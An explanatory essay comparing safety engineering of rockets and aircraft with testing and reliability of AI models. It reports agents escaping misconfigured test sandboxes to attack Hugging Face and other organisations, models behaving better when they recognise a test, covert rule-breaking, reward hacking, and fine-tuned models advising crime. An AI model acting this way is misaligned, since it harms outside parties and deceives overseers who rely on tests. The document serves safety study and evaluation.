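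Rocket engineers use tests to check their models. A vibration test produces many measurements that they can compare with the model's predictions. A mismatch can reveal something they left out of the model, even if the part survives the test.

### Where the conditions hold

The table applies these conditions to a sensor, a chatbot with a narrow task, and an AI agent that founds and runs a company. The last example comes from Byrnes, who imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, doing what Jeff Bezos did with Amazon.

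| | Sensor on a space probe | Chatbot that sorts a company's letters | Agent that runs a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must it do? | Report one quantity at set intervals, within stated limits of noise and drift | Choose the category a trained clerk would choose | Whatever makes the company succeed, which nobody can list in advance |
| What will it meet? | Known ranges of heat, radiation and vibration | Mostly letters like earlier ones, with a few odd or hostile ones | Markets, rivals and technologies that may not exist yet |
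| Can engineers derive its performance from its parts? | Yes | No, but they can measure it on old letters | No, and old cases are a poor guide |

Nobody can use a chatbot's billions of internal numbers to calculate how often it will mistake a customer's complaint for an order. A company can instead test it on 30,000 old letters, and if it makes no mistakes, the rule of three supports an error rate below 1 in 10,000. That figure applies only while new letters resemble the old ones, so it may no longer hold once customers start writing about a product newer than the test letters.

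Byrnes argues that an AI able to invent a new kind of business would be valuable precisely because nobody could write down beforehand what it should do. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, for example, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because he and his staff had not yet invented it. Such an AI would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check each one.

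### The case for a long specification

Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's head of mission alignment when Byrnes wrote, takes the opposite view. In 2021 he tweeted that people worried about human extinction from AI were making a very foolish mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other fields wholesale. The next year he called for hundreds of pages of documentation specifying, for each area of use, how an AI should behave and how much error is acceptable.

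Evidence from aviation gives Byrnes some support. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check a system properly against its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves, as with the 737 MAX. If experienced engineers make their main mistakes in deciding what a system must do, AI developers who never write that down are unlikely to do better. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that developers' specifications for their chatbots keep growing as the models become more capable. Another commenter would specify only the outcomes to avoid and the states in which they could happen. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, its designers should keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm.

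Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to meet the engineering standard even for a rule such as "don't break the law". A clever AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. A single line telling an AI not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages if the AI follows the spirit of its instructions.

The second half of that reply is hasty. Even a conscientious nurse needs to be told which drugs the clinic lets nurses prescribe, and a long document can answer many such questions. But the document is not evidence that a model will follow it, and developers cannot check a language model the way aircraft engineers check software they understand.

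Byrnes thinks AI developers should keep engineering standards, which he considers the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time. He suspects that a usable specification for a very capable AI would describe its motives instead of its actions, but he admits he doesn't know what such a specification would look like.

### Reliable on a dry track

One commenter thinks Byrnes sets the wrong standard, since engineers make cars safer without predicting all their effects on society. AI developers could similarly aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for single responses of a particular kind, which might solve a large part of the problem.

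Byrnes answers that the commenter is treating reliability and robustness as the same thing. A reliable system works consistently in the conditions its makers tested, while a robust one keeps working when conditions change. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and 10% reliable in cold rain. Engineers call such a systematic difference between test conditions and those in use a distribution shift. Byrnes accepts that developers can make language models reliable, but he thinks the models are much less robust. His evidence is that after years of work, nobody has built one that users cannot jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safety training.

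A small share of unfamiliar requests can cause most of an AI model's failures. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests and 9 in 10 unusual ones, and 1 request in 1,000 is unusual. It then fails on about 1 in 1,000 requests overall, and about nine-tenths of those failures come from unusual requests. Tests that included only ordinary requests would underestimate the overall failure rate by a factor of ten.

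In this example, the commenter is right if the company can recognise unusual requests and send them to a person, because the model then keeps its failure rate of 1 in 10,000. That is practical for sorting letters, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to handle whatever comes up. Byrnes expects developers to build such agents anyway because the financial rewards would be enormous.

Gradual progress lets developers test each slightly better model before building the next, which some people expect to solve the problem. But these tests could miss a danger that begins at some threshold. Byrnes compares this approach to worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and first testing one with a tenth of the yield. A safe result would not show that the full bomb was safe. Problems that grow steadily with capability would give a warning first, and the attack on Hugging Face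 was arguably a warning of this kind.

### From insecure code to bank robbery

Engineers can at least list rain as a condition to worry about, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues came across an AI failure that would have been hard to list in advance. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

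An engineer asked how this training could go wrong would have predicted insecure code, and perhaps carelessness in other technical work. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found a much broader effect. They wrote questions in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

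Training on bad advice in any of the subjects produced about the same amount of misconduct, which was more than training on insecure code produced. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. When good and bad training data were mixed, a quarter of the health answers had to be wrong before misconduct appeared, while for code the share was three-quarters. Wang and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues, who found that much smaller models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent.

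The broad misalignment depended on the model giving insecure code to users who had not asked for it. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same code but had the user ask for it for teaching purposes, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that grew stronger normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

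Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, so the model also picks up the rest of their behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with published weights. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

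*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes a different cause, that fine-tuning weakens the effects of the model's earlier training in good behaviour. It compared three versions of a Qwen model: before that training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. The first and third gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, and the second gave a low one. But Wang and colleagues found just as much misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and was not broadly misaligned before the fine-tuning. The loss of safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation. Both processes may contribute, since fine-tuning could weaken a model's usual character while also giving it a worse one.

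Now that researchers know about emergent misalignment, they can predict some of it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning and used it to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. But researchers still need to know which questions to test.

### A preference hidden in numbers

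A second surprise, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning, came from training data that looked harmless. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They deleted anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's, even though someone inspecting the training data would have seen only three-digit numbers.

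Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depends on details few people would think to check. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power and trains a small addition to the original model, which stays unchanged. In one test with a Qwen model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50%, but only when the model received the same opening instructions in the test as in training, including the sentence telling it that it was Qwen. Without those instructions, the share was 13%.

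The size of the LoRA addition also affected how well a preference passed on. A preference for cats passed on best with a small addition and a preference for eagles with a larger one, while a preference for dolphins did not pass on at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, which is reassuring for developers who train whole models. But their explanation may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service works.

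### Measuring an agent's consistency

Developers can measure failures much better when they already know what to look for. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

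(2*p* − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose one AI agent always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of succeeding each time it tries any of them. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. A company can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. The second may fail at any task, and its chance of doing the same one correctly five times in a row is about 33%.

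Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, even with deliberate randomness switched off wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. To measure robustness, the researchers compared each agent's normal accuracy with its accuracy under changed conditions. Most agents coped well when tools returned errors, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. An engineer used to machines would probably have expected the tool errors to cause more trouble than the rewording.

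The researchers also asked agents how confident they were in their results. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Calibration has improved in recent models, but good calibration isn't enough to decide which results to check. An agent that reported 80% confidence on every task, and succeeded on 80% of them, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports wouldn't help anyone find its mistakes. On the research tasks, recent models were no better than earlier ones at reporting lower confidence when they had failed, and some were worse.

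Two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, mostly on the customer-service tasks. Those results cover two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. Errors in the answer keys can also distort the results. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 customer-service tasks, and agents looked better calibrated after the researchers dropped those tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

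Rare disasters are the hardest to include in a score. To calculate safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the rate of rule violations by their average severity and subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1, so an agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks and one that commits a minor violation on 4% both score 0.99. If the severe violation is wiping a customer database, few companies would consider the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results on other measures can't hide such failures, but the averaging within the safety score can still hide them.

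### Forecasting what a test is too small to show

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous instructions each time someone asks, it will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 requests. Over a million requests, it has about a 63% chance of giving them at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They use the fact that a model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. For every query they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, even if the model refuses almost every time. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches. In their experiments it roughly followed

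−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants that they fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

Suppose that in a test, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 at least 1 in 60. A developer could learn from 1,000 queries that wide use would probably turn up a query that elicits the behavior fairly often.

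Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their combinations of test size and number of queries, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was about 50-fold, so some forecasts were very far off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query and uses those estimates to make similar forecasts.

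Both methods require someone to name the unwanted behaviour first. The method from Jones and colleagues could estimate how often a model trained on insecure code recommends bank robbery, but only if someone had thought to test for that. Both methods also assume that the queries in use will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

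### When a corrected failure returns

SpaceX removed the cause of the 2019 Crew Dragon explosion by fitting discs that keep propellant from leaking into the helium pipes. Anyone who understands the plumbing can see why the discs work, and they work the same way on every flight. Engineers can usually trace an unexpected problem in a rocket to a physical cause like this one and change the design to remove it, though NASA knew about O-ring erosion and foam strikes for years without fixing them.

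Emergent misalignment also seemed easy to correct at first. After Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, they retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered them to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. The health advice may have suppressed the broader misalignment without undoing what caused it.

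Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw rapid recovery when they retrained a Qwen model on good financial advice, but noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model, so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but it shows how easily a superficial feature of the data can produce what looks like recovery.

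*Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the failure can come back. It reports tests of three common corrections. The first mixes harmless examples into the bad training data, and the second trains the model afterwards on helpful, harmless and honest answers. The third, inoculation prompting, explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to produce it when nobody asks. All three reduced misconduct overall, and the models could pass standard tests. But the models misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original training data or, after inoculation prompting, the request used in training.

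Something similar happened with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms that learning to cheat can lead to wider misconduct and that inoculation prompting reduces it. The researchers also trained the model on made-up documents, hoping to instil a belief that would protect it in the same way. Tests of the model's behaviour suggested it had adopted the belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned.

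A developer who retrains a model can see that it behaves better on the test prompts. Unlike the Crew Dragon engineers, the developer usually can't show that the cause is gone, so the same tendency may return in a context nobody tested.

Looking inside the model may eventually help predict failures. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature grew stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before their behavioural tests detected any misconduct. They suggest using such features as an early warning, but they already knew what misconduct they were looking for. Rao and colleagues also found that another proposed internal sign did not consistently match how their model behaved.

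## What can testing show about an AI system?

Every copy of an AI model contains the same numbers, so a developer can test exactly what customers will use, and testing doesn't wear the model out. NASA could never have flown the 810 missions needed to confirm that it met its limit on crew losses, but a company can run 810 trials on a chatbot in minutes and repeat them whenever it changes the model.

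### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. That may be enough for a company that sorts a few dozen letters a day, but a service with a million uses a day could still fail almost 1,000 times daily. The table shows how many failure-free trials such a service would need to support stricter limits on its failure rate, and what those trials would cost at one cent each.

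| Failures allowed | Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 |
| 1 a day | 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 |
| 1 a year | 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion | $11 million |

A large developer could afford any of these for a chatbot that gives short answers, but agents cost far more to test. If each trial uses $10 of computing, supporting the limit of one failure a day would cost $30 million.

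Someone also has to decide whether each trial was a failure. At a minute per answer, checking 3 million answers would take one person about 25 working years, so developers leave most of the checking to programs or other AI models, which miss some failures. If *d* is the share of failures that a test reveals, *n* clean trials support only

*p* < 3/(*n* × *d*)

With a checker that misses one failure in five, *d* is 0.8, and 3,000 clean trials support a rate below 1 in 800.

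The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people use the model. Running one request 3,000 times measures the failure rate for that request alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Further attempts at the same tasks would add information only about the last group. METR would need more tasks to learn more about what the agent can do in general. For the same reason, METR (2026) calculates its margins of error by resampling whole families of tasks first, then single tasks, then attempts.

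A random sample of requests does not represent those of attackers, who choose their requests to make the model fail. An attacker can try thousands of wordings, and one that works on one copy of the model will probably work on the others because all the copies are identical.

### How far does reliability trail capability?

METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an expected success rate of 80%. Neither horizon measures how long the agent can work by itself. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score the results.

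METR fits a curve to each agent's results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the agent's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Turned round, the longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, these two figures imply that *β* is 1, and the same curve gives the task length for any other success rate.

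| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1 minute |

On this curve, raising an agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% requires tasks a tenth as long. An agent that can do two days' work half the time would therefore match a relatively unreliable rocket only on ten-minute tasks.

The last three rows extend the curve well beyond what METR reports. METR gives no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 80% figure is not measured separately. METR (2026) warns that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit easy and hard tasks independently, so an agent that improves on long tasks can appear to get worse at the 80% level.

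The curve is also based on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. In that range, a small change in the required success rate could change the task length greatly, so the ten-minute figure could be far too high or far too low.

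METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. When *β* is 1, the failure rate on a short task is roughly *t*/*h*, so it halves each time the horizon doubles. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting the failure rate tenfold, which takes a little over three doublings. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, reliability on short tasks like METR's would gain about one nine a year. Rabanser and colleagues found much slower gains in reliability, though they measured it differently.

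According to the same report, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, completes tasks that take a person about a working week. The report draws on *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update METR published after its older tasks had become too short to measure the best models.

METR's time horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The human times add further error because they come from only a few people per task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if these times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.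 But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what a particular model can do.

Test results are even weaker evidence about work that a program cannot score. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

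OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks in its own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

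Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. At OpenAI, raising the success rate from about 50% to 80% therefore requires tasks about a tenth as long, compared with a quarter as long for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. His figure for OpenAI already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools, an adjustment that involves some guesswork. Part of the difference from METR's horizons also arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may work up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the remaining gap is too large for this to explain.

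### Models that recognise a test

A rocket engine burns the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Its training data includes a great deal about how researchers test language models, and an unlikely story or a temptation placed too conveniently may give the test away. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had models judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

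A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found evidence of this in September 2025. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's chain of thought often included remarks that it might be being tested. Further experiments indicated that this suspicion made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at noticing tests.

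Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when the company's researchers suppressed the internal activity that accompanies recognising a test.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Failures are then only a tenth as frequent in testing as in use, so *d* is 0.1. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials would support a failure rate in use below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal anything about its behaviour in use. Developers cannot measure the share of recognised tests from the chain of thought alone, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

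AI systems don't always behave better when they recognise a test. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested. An agent that believes everything it encounters is part of a test may take less care with a stranger's server than it would in deployment. Tests can therefore overestimate misconduct as well as underestimate it.

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can likewise study records of real use, with their users' permission, or build tests from them. This works well for frequent misconduct, but badly for anything so rare or harmful that a developer would want to find it before release.

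### Tests that reach the outside world

SpaceX had kept people away from the test stand where a Crew Dragon exploded in 2019. Engineers know how much propellant a vehicle holds, so they can calculate how far debris from an explosion could fly. An AI agent that gets from its test environment onto the internet can do harm at any distance.

Hugging Face was one of several victims. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three other organisations during evaluations dating back to April, which its testers had misconfigured. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

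Testing may be one of the most dangerous stages in developing agents that can attack computers, though developers usually think of it as the stage before a model can harm anyone outside the company. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they remove safeguards, set hard problems and reward it for persistence. They also have to choose a sandbox before they know how good the model is at escaping from one. A rocket engineer can determine the size of the danger area before the first firing, but an AI developer has to estimate it from earlier models and leave a generous margin.

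The safest arrangement is a test environment with no physical connection to the outside. Developers can fill it with imitation websites and companies and count how often an agent attacks targets it was told to leave alone. But an imitation internet is small and easily looks artificial, so the agent can more easily recognise the test. Connecting the agent to real services makes the test more convincing, but an escape would then do more harm. Developers can reduce this trade-off by spending more on the imitation, though they will find it hard to know when a very capable model can no longer distinguish it from the real internet.

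### Does advanced AI have to work the first time?

Steven Byrnes compares very capable AI to his former colleagues' solar probe. He expects the makers of such AI to get no second try once their systems first have a chance to take power irreversibly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, also use the space probe as an analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can learn from failures before an AI system becomes able to overpower humanity, but that what they learn has to work on the first system that can, because nobody will be left to correct the mistake if it doesn't.

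Supporters of iterative deployment expect developers to release each system, see how it fails, correct it and apply the lessons to the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and says that in such a world developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. This resembles how SpaceX develops Starship more than how engineers build a space probe.

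In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first try that could end in catastrophe, but he rejected the claim that they could learn little about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether weaker and stronger systems fail in similar ways.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes have to assume that some failures will be impossible to repair and that tests on weaker systems won't reveal their causes clearly enough to fix them. The first assumption is less obvious than the comparison with a space probe suggests. In 2024, NASA engineers repaired Voyager 1 from more than 20 billion kilometres away by moving some of its software off a failed memory chip. They could do this because the probe still responded to commands. An AI model on its developer's servers is far easier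 to reach than Voyager, and the comparison fits only if the model successfully resists correction or has copied itself elsewhere.

The case for iterative deployment also depends on several assumptions. Serious dangers must first appear in a mild form. Developers must notice them, find the cause and correct it before the next system arrives. And no failure along the way can be too large to recover from. Small steps alone don't ensure this. If each of ten releases has a 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%. That total falls only if what developers learn from each release reduces the risk of the next by more than its greater abilities increase it.

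Developers may have less time to study each level of AI ability before reaching the next, because progress appears to be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks studying AI development inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of a serious bottleneck ahead, although human researchers were still in charge.

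Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months AI causes a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Even among people who worry about AI takeover, few share that timetable, and most expect such risks to be a few years away. But his view shows that someone can expect to learn a great deal from weaker systems and still fear there won't be time to use what they learn.

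The breaches of 2026 give each side some support. They were serious, but everyone survived, and developers could still switch off the agents responsible. OpenAI tightened its safeguards as a result. Supporters of iterative deployment can argue that the breaches gave a clear warning while doing limited harm. However, OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, and another of its models got out in September, after the company had begun its repairs.

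The July attack is weaker evidence about a power-seeking AI system, since the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how their test was scored. The attack shows neither that humanity would survive one by a more capable system trying to avoid being switched off, nor that such a system is likely to exist. We also can't estimate from the breaches how often agents escape, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without incident.

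Developers could gather better evidence by listing the failures they expect, and how often they expect each one, before they train each new model, and publishing the list afterwards. If the lists for several generations in a row included the serious failures that occurred, and the planned corrections worked, iterative deployment would look much safer.

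## Which engineering practices can AI developers use, and in what changed form?

Engineers who build critical systems such as autopilots start by describing the world the system will work in and finish by arguing that the system is safe enough to use. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this work into eight steps. The table gives an aircraft example of each step and shows who could carry out that step for a product built on a large language model.

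| Step | On an aircraft | For a product built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Weather, aerodynamics, sensors, pilots | The company that builds the application |
| 2. State what the system must do | Keep the altitude within a set range | The application builder |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | The application builder |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | The application builder |
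| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | A new fire extinguisher may itself fail | The application builder |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | The design of the control software | Nobody for the model; the application builder for the software around it |
| 7. Verify that the system meets its safety requirements | Code review and testing | As for step 6 |
| 8. Make the safety case | The argument for putting the aircraft into service | The application builder and the model's developer, as far as steps 6 and 7 allow |

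The application builder has to do the first five steps because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that these developers work through a few representative applications in detail to see whether their methods would be good enough.

But a developer that uses its own models is also an application builder. It knows which computers its agents run on, which tools they have and which employees watch them, so it can carry out the first five steps itself. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a setting.

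Nobody can yet do steps 6 and 7 for a learned model, because both depend on understanding how it works in every circumstance. Engineers can still specify and verify a guard that limits what the model does.

### Wrong requirements and weak protection

Aircraft makers are very good at step 7, though the work is slow and expensive. They rely mainly on code review, automated analysis of the program text and testing, with very little mathematical proof. Because they do this step well, the accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, such as the 737 MAX crashes, began at step 5.

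AI developers have to worry about both requirements and verification. Aircraft accidents come from bad requirements partly because the industry has nearly eliminated accidents caused by systems that fail to meet their requirements, so the pattern doesn't show that verification matters less.

Some researchers hope to solve the verification problem directly. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe" AI, which would combine a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as an exception to the weak methods they found elsewhere, but they find only steps 1, 4 and 7 in it. The proposal doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis, checking the requirements or the safety case, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to go wrong. For example, developers might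 prove that an agent never emails a customer's address to an outsider, but overlook the risk that it emails the customer's diagnosis.

None of the company or national safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 mentioned guards or backup components of a different design. The frameworks relied on red-teaming to find bad behaviour and on changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, to remove it. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise this approach because it relies for protection on the model itself, which nobody can verify. Later research, in which models misbehaved again after correction, supports their criticism.

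Developers have since added more protection outside the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes, monitoring and access limits, as well as training the model to behave well. It says the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. This fits Nancy Leveson's view that safety is a property of a whole system. On that view, a hospital could learn little about whether to use a language model from a certificate for the model alone.

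*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. Engineers expected the probe's legs to produce brief false signals when they extended during the descent. As specified, the software took these signals to mean that the probe had landed, and it shut down the engines while the probe was still in the air. Because both the legs and the software met their requirements, engineers could not have found the danger by listing broken parts or removed it by making the parts more reliable.

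Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a government agency, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also needs a model of the process, a set of assumptions about how it works and what state it is in. Many accidents happen because this model is wrong. The lander's software treated the probe as if it were on the ground when it was still falling. Similarly, the OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue in June 2026 may have assumed that the agents' scanning of the network was a normal part of the test.

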